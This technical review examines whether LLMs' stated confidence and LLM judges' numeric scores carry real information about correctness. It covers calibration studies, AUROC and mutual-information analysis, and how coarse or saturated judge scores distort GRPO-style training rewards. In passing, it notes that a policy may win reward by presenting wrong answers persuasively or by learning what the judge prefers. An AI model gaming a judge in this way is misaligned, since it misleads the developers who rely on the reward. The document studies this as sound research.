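The test also exaggerates overconfidence because of how its questions were chosen. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 that several leading models got wrong went to human reviewers. This favours those on which models are confidently mistaken, at least for the models used to filter the questions.

The second problem is errors in the answer key. The February entry describes an investigation in which the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong, which the exam's team partly confirmed. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, which worsens its calibration score. This bias matters more as models improve, because errors in the key will account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

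### Training on human preferences

Noise explains why overconfidence varies with difficulty, but not why the numbers are too high overall. Many people suspect that models learn this from human feedback. In this training, people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model will score them higher, and the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not that confidence is justified.

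Michael and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but don't test it. Sun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that people take assurance at face value. In a second experiment, they showed people a model's answer, with or without its stated confidence, and let them revise their own. Seeing only the answer increased people's overconfidence by 4.2 points. Seeing the confidence too increased it by 7.6 points, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than seeing only the answer.

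Preference training could raise every stated confidence number, which fits the 10-point addition in the worked example, but it wouldn't by itself make a model underconfident on easy questions. Another suspected cause is suggestibility. The paper on DiNCo, a method for correcting stated confidence, argues that a model may accept a claim because it has too little information to reject it.

### Components that raise the number

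Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two small open models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its own answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers in the conversation with correct ones, leaving everything else unchanged. They kept the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

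Next, they estimated how much each internal component contributed to the difference. The components were attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The strongest contributors that survived further tests were mostly in the middle and later layers. At least eight of the top ten recurred across the question sets. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in the models reduced the preference for high numbers by 74% to 79%.

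Zhao and colleagues then used a technique known as steering. Just before the model wrote its number, they subtracted part of the average difference between the original and altered conversations from each of the ten components' outputs. The table compares the best result for each case with Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the finished numbers using labelled answers.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE with steering | ECE with Platt scaling |
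|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Steering removes most of the calibration error, which is good evidence that these components help to cause it. But Platt scaling does better in all four cases and needs no access to the model's internals. The steering figures are also slightly inflated because they use the strength that worked best on the same questions. Gains were smaller on MMLU, where Qwen's ECE fell only from 0.281 to 0.188. Results were similar for the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, but they don't show that the same few components matter in a frontier model.

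Better calibration may not help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. Qwen answered about 21% of the Natural Questions correctly, so stating 21% confidence for every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.165. Its actual score was 0.485 before steering and 0.159 afterwards, only slightly better than if it had always stated 21%. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether steering changed how well the stated confidences rank answers.

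### Judges rating answers they did not write

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models rating their own answers. In Michael and colleagues' study, the closest test of a model as a judge is HaluEval. Each model read a short passage, a question and a supplied answer, and stated only the probability that the answer was correct. About half of the answers were deliberate fabrications, and 52% were correct.

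| Model | Mean stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 89% | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 0.45 |

All 11 models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 4's result is particularly bad for a reward, because its mean confidence was at most about nine points higher for correct answers than for fabricated ones. Even if it had given every correct answer 100%, its mean confidence in the fabricated ones would have to be about 91% to produce the overall mean. On LifeEval, the same model's mean confidence in its own guesses was four points too low, so a model's calibration on its own answers can be a poor guide to its behaviour as a judge.

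The result for o3 is harder to interpret because its ECE would have been just as low if it had stated 54% for every answer, and the study doesn't report how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

HaluEval also differs from a judge's task in that the prompt told the models they had written the answers themselves. The average excess was 17 points, about as large as the rise Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when an answer appeared as the model's own. Attributing the answers to the models might therefore account for much of the excess, although the two studies used different models.

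Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that disagreement with the judge can affect stated confidence more than a mistake does. On PopQA, they replaced Qwen's confident wrong answers with four kinds of substitute and used the raw scores from which the model calculates token probabilities to measure how its preference for high numbers changed.

| Substitute for the model's wrong answer | Change in preference for high numbers |
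|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.5 |
| Correct answer in other words | −8.2 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.7 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | −8.7 |

Replacing "architect" with the correct "politician" as someone's occupation lowered confidence about as much as replacing it with "board game" would.

The experiment can't show how common this reaction is, because the researchers chose questions on which the correct answer lowered confidence. On other questions, the correct answer raised confidence, and the same analysis of those found ten entirely different components. Kim and Kang's comparison, which did not select questions in this way, found only a small bias towards a model's own wrong answers.

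None of these experiments varied question difficulty for a judge. Such a test would have to control how many of the supplied answers are right. Suppose a judge states 80% for every answer, and the policy is right on 70% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones. The judge's overconfidence rises from 10 points to 70 only because the policy makes more mistakes. The overall level of confidence cancels out in selection and group-relative training, so for those uses the test would also need to check whether the gap between the judge's numbers for right and wrong answers to the same question shrinks as questions get harder.

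## How much does a coarse number say about correctness?

The number of distinct values a judge uses is a poor guide to how informative they are. Judge B, which writes 99 for every right answer and 97 for every wrong one, separates them perfectly with two values. A judge that picked at random from all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 would give no information about correctness. A stated confidence is useful to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and information theory measures this reduction in bits.

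### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome as well as the spread of a set of confidences. If each possible outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Suppose 70% of a policy's answers are right. The entropy of correctness, *Y*, is then

*H*(*Y*) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits

This is less than the 1 bit of an even split because always guessing "right" would be correct more than half the time.

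Mutual information is the amount by which the judge's number, *C*, lowers that uncertainty:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

The last term is the average uncertainty about correctness that remains after the developer sees the number. Mutual information is 0 if the number is independent of correctness, and equals *H*(*Y*) if correctness can always be determined from the number.

The mutual information also equals *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *Y*), so it cannot exceed *H*(*C*), the entropy of the stated numbers. It can be much lower. For example, the judge that writes random whole numbers has an entropy of 6.66 bits and a mutual information of 0.

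Confidence numbers can't carry more information about correctness than their own entropy. This limit seldom matters, because correctness itself has an entropy of at most 1 bit. Qwen3-32B used eight different values for film reviews, which allow up to 3 bits. It does matter when a model writes nearly the same number every time. If a judge writes 95 for 99 answers out of 100 and 90 for the other, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

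### A worked example

Suppose a judge rates 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and uses only three values.

| Judge writes | Right | Wrong | Share right | Entropy of correctness (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 50 | 12 | 81% | 0.709 |
| 90 | 15 | 10 | 60% | 0.971 |
| 80 | 5 | 8 | 38% | 0.961 |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.881 |

The judge writes 95 for 62 answers, 90 for 25 and 80 for 13. The average uncertainty that remains is therefore

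0.62 × 0.709 + 0.25 × 0.971 + 0.13 × 0.961 = 0.807 bits

and the mutual information is 0.881 − 0.807 = 0.074 bits, about 8% of the original uncertainty. Working from the other formula gives the same result. The stated numbers have an entropy of 1.310 bits, of which 1.236 remain when correctness is known, and the difference is again 0.074. So almost all the variation in the judge's numbers is unrelated to whether the answers are right.

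AUROC needs only a count of pairs. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one.

| Result | Calculation | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer has the higher number | 50 × 18 + 15 × 8 | 1,020 | 48.6% |
| Tie | 50 × 12 + 15 × 10 + 5 × 8 | 790 | 37.6% |
| Wrong answer has the higher number | 15 × 12 + 5 × 22 | 290 | 13.8% |

With ties counting half, AUROC is (1,020 + 395) / 2,100 = 0.67.

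The same confidence numbers have an AUROC of 0.67 and carry 0.07 bits of information about correctness, though the first figure sounds more useful. Without the confidence numbers, a developer who calls every answer right is correct 70 times out of 100. With them, the best strategy is to call the answers rated 80 wrong and the rest right, which is correct 73 times. Keeping only the answers rated 95 gains more, raising accuracy from 70% to 81%, but it discards 20 right answers.

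The right answer gets the higher number in 78% of the pairs that aren't tied. If a finer scale ranked the tied pairs equally well, AUROC would rise to 0.78. That is probably optimistic, because ties are more likely between answers that the judge can barely tell apart.

Neither measure can replace the other. Mutual information ignores the order of the numbers, so it would still be 0.074 bits if the judge had swapped its 95s and 80s, although AUROC would fall to 0.33 and a policy trained on the scores would learn to make mistakes. Mutual information is also biased upwards in small samples. With three values and 100 answers, the estimate would average about 0.014 bits even if the numbers were unrelated to correctness. The bias grows with the number of values. If every answer had a different number, even random numbers would appear to predict correctness perfectly, because each number would identify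 its answer. AUROC doesn't have this bias, so it is the safer way to compare a coarse score with a fine one.

### AUROC across questions

Measured AUROCs for stated confidence are often close to the one in the example. Xia and colleagues found an average of 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA across eleven models. Merdjanovska and colleagues found 0.661 for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets. In both studies, the models rated their own answers.

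ECE differed far more between Xia and colleagues' two datasets. It was 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA, where the models were wrong far more often.

A finer score did not add much information about correctness either. Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the written number with a score based on the probabilities of its digits. This raised the number of distinct values on SST-2 from 8 to 630, but it raised average AUROC over the four datasets only from 0.661 to 0.670. That difference of 0.009 could easily be chance, since random numbers scored 0.482 in the same test, which is 0.018 below the expected 0.5.

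Some newer models do better. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* gives AUROCs for 33 models available in spring 2026. The models answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions and stated a confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model or family | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, eight models | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B | 0.79 and 0.80 |
| Google Gemini, seven models | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 |

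The average AUROC over all 33 models is about 0.70. It also varies by subject, with a mean of 0.75 on applied and professional questions but 0.66 on formal reasoning, which makes stated confidence less useful for rewarding proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.71, but its AUROC was 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49 on natural science. That model's run was incomplete, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error.

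A higher AUROC doesn't always mean that a model has become better at doubting its mistakes. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Gemma 3 had answered 321 questions wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 answered 83% of these correctly, but on the rest its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's, so the improvement on these questions was mostly in accuracy. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80 and confidence in the remaining mistakes fell by 7.9 points, which is a real gain in self-assessment.

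The *Atlas* also compares these AUROCs with a separate test in which 20 of the models could keep or withdraw each answer. The rank correlation between how well a model's decisions tracked correctness in that test and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.00. The two tests used different questions as well as different formats, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a good AUROC on its own exam answers will make a good judge.

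### A good score without reading the answer

All the AUROCs above compare answers to different questions, so they could reflect question difficulty alone. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, an estimator based only on difficulty reaches an AUROC of 0.83. Each question's difficulty is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each answer is right with probability *p* = 1 − difficulty, and the estimator assigns every answer a confidence of *p*.

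The AUROC of 0.83 can be worked out exactly. Right answers come more often from easy questions, so among them the density of *p* is 2*p*, while among wrong answers it is 2(1 − *p*). The chance that a random right answer has the higher number is

∫₀¹ 2*p*(2*p* − *p*²) d*p* = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

The estimator also provides 0.28 bits of information about correctness, almost four times as much as the judge in the worked example, but none of that information helps to choose between two answers to the same question.

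The quantity that matters for best-of-n and group-relative training is the mutual information that remains once the question, *Q*, is known:

*I*(*C*; *Y* | *Q*) = *H*(*Y* | *Q*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*, *Q*)

In the simulation, correctness starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the question removes 0.28 bits and leaves 0.72. A judge that read the answers could remove some or all of the rest, but the difficulty estimator can't remove any of it, because the question already determines its number.

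A cruder estimator in the same simulation resembles real stated confidence even more closely. For each answer, it independently outputs 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its AUROC is 0.67 and its mutual information is 0.08 bits, almost identical to the judge's figures in the worked example. An AUROC between 0.64 and 0.67 is therefore no evidence that a model has examined the answer.

Real models contain difficulty signals of this kind. Xia and colleagues' probe, which reads a model's state before it answers, had an AUROC of 0.68 on SciQ and 0.82 on PopQA, higher than stated confidence on both.

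### Why pooled scores hide the difference

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, split the overall AUROC into a part from pairs of answers to the same question and a part from pairs that span two questions:

AUROC = (*N*ₛ*A*ₛ + *N*_d*A*_d) / (*N*ₛ + *N*_d)

Here *N*ₛ is the number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, and *A*ₛ is the fraction of those pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. *N*_d and *A*_d are the same quantities for pairs from different questions.

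*N*ₛ is very small. If a test has 100 questions with the same number of answers each, at most 1% of the pairs come from the same question. If *A*ₛ rose from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changed, overall AUROC would rise by at most 0.005, so it would barely distinguish a useless selector from an ideal one.

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Their main score was the gap between the model's most probable next token and its twentieth choice, averaged over the whole response, rather than a confidence stated by the model. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher score in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Because 99% of the pairs came from different questions, the overall AUROC was 0.799, which barely reflects the weaker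 same-question result.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Comparisons across questions include those a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart. Comparisons within a question are possible only if the model gave both right and wrong answers to it. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on these mixed questions alone. Average certainty then ranked the easier of two questions higher 66.6% of the time, down from 74.0% on the full set. Within questions, certainty ranked a right answer above a wrong one 61.5% of the time when every question had equal weight, and the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Without the extreme questions, a model's certainty may thus be only moderately good at ranking either questions or answers to the same question.

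Certainty over the opening tokens of a response already ranked questions well by difficulty, but it barely helped to tell right responses from wrong ones. Certainty was most informative about correctness near the end of the response, where the model settles on an answer.

An agent's confidence can rise or fall as it works through a task with many steps. If it states more confidence near the end of a task and its failed attempts stop early, its confidence will seem to predict success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines an AUROC that compares only numbers stated at the same step of the same task.

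### Stated confidence within a question

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, compared stated confidence across answers to the same question. Nine open models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, answered about 17,000 mathematics, exam and reasoning questions 30 times each. After each answer, the model rated its confidence without further reasoning. The researchers then used the ratings to weight a vote among the answers.

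| Signal | ECE | Brier | Right answer ranked higher, same question | Unweighted votes that 10 weighted votes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Written number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| Token probability of "1" | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The written 0 or 1 had the lowest ECE but was the least useful for voting. The number from 0 to 100 had the best Brier score but ranked right answers above wrong ones only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The calibration scores were calculated after a correction fitted to the data, which favours signals whose only error is being too high or too low overall. Unlike ECE and the Brier score, the same-question ranking put the four signals in the same order as their usefulness for voting.

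The 56.1% depends on how the researchers treated ties. Their formula gives ties no credit, but a score that can only be 0 or 1 produces so many ties that it could hardly have reached 52.2% under that formula. They probably counted each tie as half or left ties out. If they left ties out, the comparable figure for the written number is lower than 56.1%.

Even the best of the four signals was too weak to choose an answer by itself. When the researchers took the answer with the highest token probability out of ten, accuracy was 4.5% lower than with an ordinary majority vote. This method, called best-of-n, can pick a wrong answer because that one answer was badly overrated, whereas the winner of a vote has support from several answers.

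*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a much better result. With question difficulty held constant, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models, and 0.78 on agent tasks. This is strong evidence that stated confidence is more than a difficulty estimate, at least for some models. For use as a reward, however, confidence must rank several answers to the same question. The paper's AUROC is stratified, so it compares answers within groups of similarly difficult questions, and two answers in a group can belong to different questions. A model that finds one question in the group easier than the other models do could score well without being able to rank several of its own answers to that question.

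### Judges and answers to the same prompt

The best evidence on how well judges rank responses to the same prompt comes from quality scores. Landesberg's main judge, GPT-5, scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Excluding some deliberately bad responses, 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt were tied, compared with only 16.1% in the reference scores. When GPT-5 gave different scores, it agreed with the reference 67.6% of the time. With ties counted as half, agreement was 55.2%.

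Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so a judge can match the reference well overall by recognising which prompts tend to get good responses. GPT-5 picked the best of four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Five other judges rated a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation, same prompt | Share of possible improvement captured |
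|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

All five judges did worse within a prompt than overall, but the range is wide. GPT-5.2 is a useful selector on this evidence, so weak same-prompt ranking isn't inevitable with written scores. The reference scores, which Landesberg took from an earlier project, are only stand-ins for quality, and a judge that scores responses similarly to whatever produced them would look better than it is.

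Landesberg also fitted a correction that stretched the judges' scores without changing their order. It raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but did not improve selection.

Same-prompt figures can also mislead if some of the candidates are obviously bad. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful responses to GPT-5's test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement captured rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the good responses. In a pilot with 24 prompts, all the candidates came from one model, as they do in training. The overall correlation was 0.70, but selection captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. This test is the most like a training group, but it has too few prompts for the exact figure to mean much.

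*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a larger comparison of judges, also found ratings crowded near the top of the scale. It tested 12 judges, three of them trained specifically for judging, on 5,000 prompts that each had a preferred and a rejected response. On a scale from 1 to 10, the preferred responses often scored above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower, with frequent ties. The ratings also changed between runs, about a quarter of the time even for the best judges.

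Kim and Kang had small open models state a probability for answers the models had not written, which is closer to the reward in the divisor example. Within a question, the right and wrong answers tied in 46% of comparisons and the wrong answer got the higher probability in 22%, which gives an AUROC of 0.55.

| Study | Score | Whose answers | Better answer ranked higher, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
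| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Stated confidence | The model's own | 0.56 |
| Kim and Kang | Stated confidence | Supplied answers | 0.55 |
| Landesberg, GPT-5 | Quality from 0 to 100 | Other models' | 0.55 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Token certainty | The model's own | 0.58 |

These figures translate into very little information. Finding the right answer in a pair takes 1 bit. A tie contributes nothing, and if the right answer wins a share *a* of the untied pairs, the order of the two numbers contributes

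(1 − share tied) × (1 − *H*(*a*))

where *H*(*a*) is the entropy of an outcome with probability *a*. For Kim and Kang's models, this is 0.54 × 0.025, or about 0.013 bits. GPT-5's quality scores contribute about 0.03 bits. The judge in the worked example would contribute 0.15 bits if its numbers separated answers to the same question as well as they separate answers in general. The size of the gap between two numbers could add a little to these figures, since a difference of 30 points is probably more reliable than one of 5.

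No published study seems to report this measure for the most important case, where a current frontier model states the probability that each of several answers by one policy to the same question is correct. Taubenfeld and colleagues used older open models that rated themselves, Kim and Kang used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Landesberg's judges scored quality rather than correctness. GPT-5.2's results in Landesberg's study suggest that a strong judge could do far better than 0.55, but they don't show that its stated probabilities would.

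The gap in the evidence is odd because the experiment is simple. A researcher would need a few hundred questions with known answers, about eight attempts at each by one policy, and the judge's number for every attempt. The researcher would use only questions with both right and wrong attempts, and would have to report the share of ties. Developers who train with a judge already have most of these data in their logs, but without an answer key they can't tell which of the higher numbers went to correct attempts.

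## What happens when the number is used as a training reward?

In group-relative training, an error in the judge's number matters only if it changes the advantages. Some large errors have no effect, while a five-point error can have as much effect as the largest gap the scale allows.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Lowering every number in a group by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, as the divisor example showed. *Correct Is Not Enough* proves this in a lemma for any amount that depends only on the question.

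General overconfidence therefore cancels out. The part of the hard-easy effect that raises every number on a hard question also cancels out, because all the answers in a group are to the same question. A wording that adds eight points to every number is harmless too, provided the script uses it for the whole group. If the script picks a wording at random for each answer, the shift differs between answers and does not cancel out.

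A uniform shift also cancels only if it doesn't push any score past the top of the scale. Suppose a new wording would add 10 points to each answer to the divisor question. Scores can't go above 100, so 95, 90, 90 and 65 become 100, 100, 100 and 75, and the wrong answer, 20, ties with both correct ones.

The table compares the advantages in that case with the original ones and with those when only one answer's number changes.

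| Error in the judge's numbers | 24 | 24, by another route | 20 (wrong) | 12 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (95, 90, 90, 65) | +0.85 | +0.43 | +0.43 | −1.71 |
| All 10 points higher, up to 100 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Only the answer 20 gets 10 points more | +0.56 | +0.19 | +0.93 | −1.67 |

In the last row, a wrong answer has the largest advantage in the group. This could happen because the judge would make the same mistake itself, or because the policy presented that answer more persuasively.

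Random variation between repeated requests doesn't cancel within a group of answers, since each answer gets its own random error. But it averages out over many groups, so it mostly slows training. A consistent preference for one kind of answer remains, and the policy learns to produce that kind of answer.

Errors shared across answers and errors specific to one answer both affect whether a score passes a fixed threshold. They also affect any comparison between questions, such as choosing training questions by their average score.

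### Groups with only one value

When a judge gives all eight answers in a group the same number, the policy learns nothing from them, although the developer has paid to generate and judge them.

If a judge gives a score of 95 to 90% of answers, independently each time, the chance that all eight answers in a group get 95 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

| Share of answers at the most common value | Groups of eight all at that value | Groups with exactly one exception |
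|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 79% | 15% | 32% |
| 90% | 43% | 38% |
| 95.5% | 69% | 26% |

The 79% row corresponds to GPT-5-mini's share of top marks. The last row corresponds to a judge in *Correct Is Not Enough*.

These figures are probably too low, because answers to the same question tend to get similar numbers. Suppose the judge gives 95 to every answer for half the questions and to 80% of answers for the other half. Overall, 90% of answers still get a 95, but 58% of groups are tied. Increasing the group size from eight answers to sixteen would reduce that share only to 51%, compared with a drop from 43% to 19% if the numbers were independent.

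Ties are common even when one answer is clearly preferred. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares judges' 1-to-5 ratings of two responses with GPT-4's preference between them. Llama 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied 42.5% of pairs and put 7.4% in the wrong order. InternLM2.5 20B tied 69%, put 16.9% in the right order and put 14.1% in the wrong order.

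A judge can give two answers the same score even when it can tell them apart. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges assessed descriptions of situations in a multi-step task. The stronger judge gave a 9 to 731 descriptions and a 0 to 274, so half of the pairs it scored were ties. When it ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs were tied, and the ranking was more accurate than the scores. The weaker judge was 1.4 points less accurate at ranking but 1.8 points more accurate at scoring, so its scores would have made a better training reward than the stronger judge's scores.

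### Small gaps with full weight

If the judge writes 95 for seven answers and 90 for the eighth, the mean is 94.4 and the standard deviation is 1.65, so each of the seven has an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth has −2.65. If the judge had written 5 instead of 90, the mean would be 83.75 and the standard deviation 29.8, but the advantages would be the same.

This happens whenever a group contains only two values. If *k* of *n* answers have the higher value and the gap between the values is *d*, the standard deviation is

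*d* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)) / *n*

The advantage is then √((*n* − *k*)/*k*) for the higher answers and −√(*k*/(*n* − *k*)) for the lower ones, regardless of the gap *d*. Some programs calculate the standard deviation with *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives +0.35 and −2.47 in the example, but those values don't depend on *d* either.

If the rewards in a group differ at all, the squared advantages add up to *n*, however small the differences are. A single five-point difference is enough to take a group from no weight in training to full weight. With a coarse judge, groups that have any differences usually have just one answer with a different score. When 90% of answers get 95, only 57% of groups have any differences, and two thirds of those have exactly one exception.

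The exception is often a correct answer. Suppose 70% of a policy's answers are right, and the judge gives 95 to 92% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, and 90 to the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, 56 right ones and 45 wrong ones would get 90, so more than half of the strongest penalties would fall on correct answers. Training would still move in the right direction on average, because a wrong answer is almost twice as likely to be penalised as a right one, but the policy would need many groups to learn this because the signal is noisy. The judge in this example has an AUROC of 0.53, not far below the 0.55 that Kim and Kang's small models achieved on answers to the same question.

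With two answers per group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps only the sign of their difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Every untied pair therefore gets advantages of +1 and −1, even if the rewards differ by only one point. InternLM2.5 scored the preferred response higher in only 54.5% of its untied pairs, so nearly half of the updates from those pairs would favor the wrong response.

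*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training for AI agents, proves a general lower limit on the squared error in the update estimated from one question. If the noise stays the same, the limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the variance doubles the limit. A judge that uses a narrow range of numbers therefore produces noisier updates unless its random errors are correspondingly small.

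### Leaving out the standard deviation

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three common methods on this point, leaving aside their other differences. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, while Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") doesn't. DAPO replaces groups whose rewards are all the same.

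| Judge's numbers | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 95, one at 90 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.006 and −0.044 | as GRPO |
| Seven at 95, one at 5 | +0.38 and −2.65 | +0.11 and −0.79 | as GRPO |
| Eight at 95 | 0 | 0 | group replaced |

Dr. GRPO gives the 90-point gap 18 times the weight of the five-point gap. DAPO avoids training on groups whose numbers are all the same, but with the 43% tie rate a developer would have to generate about 1.8 times as many groups to fill each batch. The replacements would include many groups in which one number differs slightly, and DAPO amplifies that small difference as much as GRPO does.

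Some experiments support dropping the division by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random noise. When the true differences are small compared with the noise, the division magnifies mostly noise. In training with a reward model fitted to pairwise preferences, removing the division improved the quality and variety of the policy's answers. With sparse, noise-free rewards, it made little difference. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, likewise found that training was more stable without the division when rewards were highly concentrated, for instance on easy questions. Neither result comes from a coarse written score, but a saturated judge produces the same concentration of rewards.

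*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that it acts as an adaptive step size, with larger updates on questions where rewards vary little. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also credits it with steadier training. The first argument concerns right-or-wrong rewards, whose variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the policy's success rate. A small variance then means that the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With a coarse judge, a small variance may mean only that the judge often gives 95, which doesn't justify a larger update.

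A more practical objection comes from *GDPO* (2026), which used separate rewards for correctness and format to train small models to call software tools. The results are averages over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO, which normalises each reward separately | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the correctness reward rose higher than with ordinary GRPO, but the models never learned the format. This failure matters here because developers often add a judge's number to another reward. If the judge's numbers all lie between 0.90 and 0.95 and the other reward is 0 or 1, the judge's numbers will have almost no influence whenever the other reward varies. Normalising the two rewards separately would give the judge's numbers, including their noise, full influence.

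### A saturated judge in a real training run

*Correct Is Not Enough* shows what saturation did to one such combined reward. A model called the planner writes the reasoning for a problem, and a second model, which stays fixed, uses it to write a program or an answer. The planner's reward is

*r* = 0.5*v* + 0.5*su*

Here *v* is 1 if the result passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and *s* is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The uplift *u* is the second model's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, with each rate estimated from three attempts.

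A second lemma covers a judge that gives every piece of reasoning the same score, *c*. If the second model succeeds with probability *q* when it has the reasoning and *q*₀ when it doesn't, the expected reward is

0.5*q* + 0.5*c*(*q* − *q*₀) = 0.5(1 + *c*)*q* − 0.5*cq*₀

The last term is the same for the whole group, so it cancels. This leaves a positive multiple of *q*, which ranks the reasoning exactly as the tests do, so the judge adds no information beyond the test results.

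The researchers compared two sources for the quality score. The first, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompted with a marking scheme, gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged samples, and the mean score was 0.990. The second was a reward model they trained on 6,000 problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several deliberately flawed versions. It was trained partly to score the good version above the flawed ones, and it did so in 99.2% of pairs on new mathematics problems.

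The table gives the results for planners based on Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of programming problems.

| Reward for the planner | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Tests only | 52.3% |
| Tests, plus prompted judge × uplift | 51.5% |
| Tests, plus trained reward model × uplift | 54.9% |
| Tests, plus trained reward model without uplift | 51.5% |

The prompted judge did about as well as no judge, as the lemma predicts. Its 0.7-point deficit is 9 problems out of 1,228. The trained reward model led to 41 more solved problems than the prompted judge. Saturation probably accounts for part of that gap, but the reward model had also learned from thousands of examples of flawed reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saturation.

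The figures may also be less certain than they look. The paper describes its main results as averages over three runs, but all 24 programming scores for trained planners correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, which would almost never happen if they were averages. If the scores come from single runs, differences of a point or two mean little.

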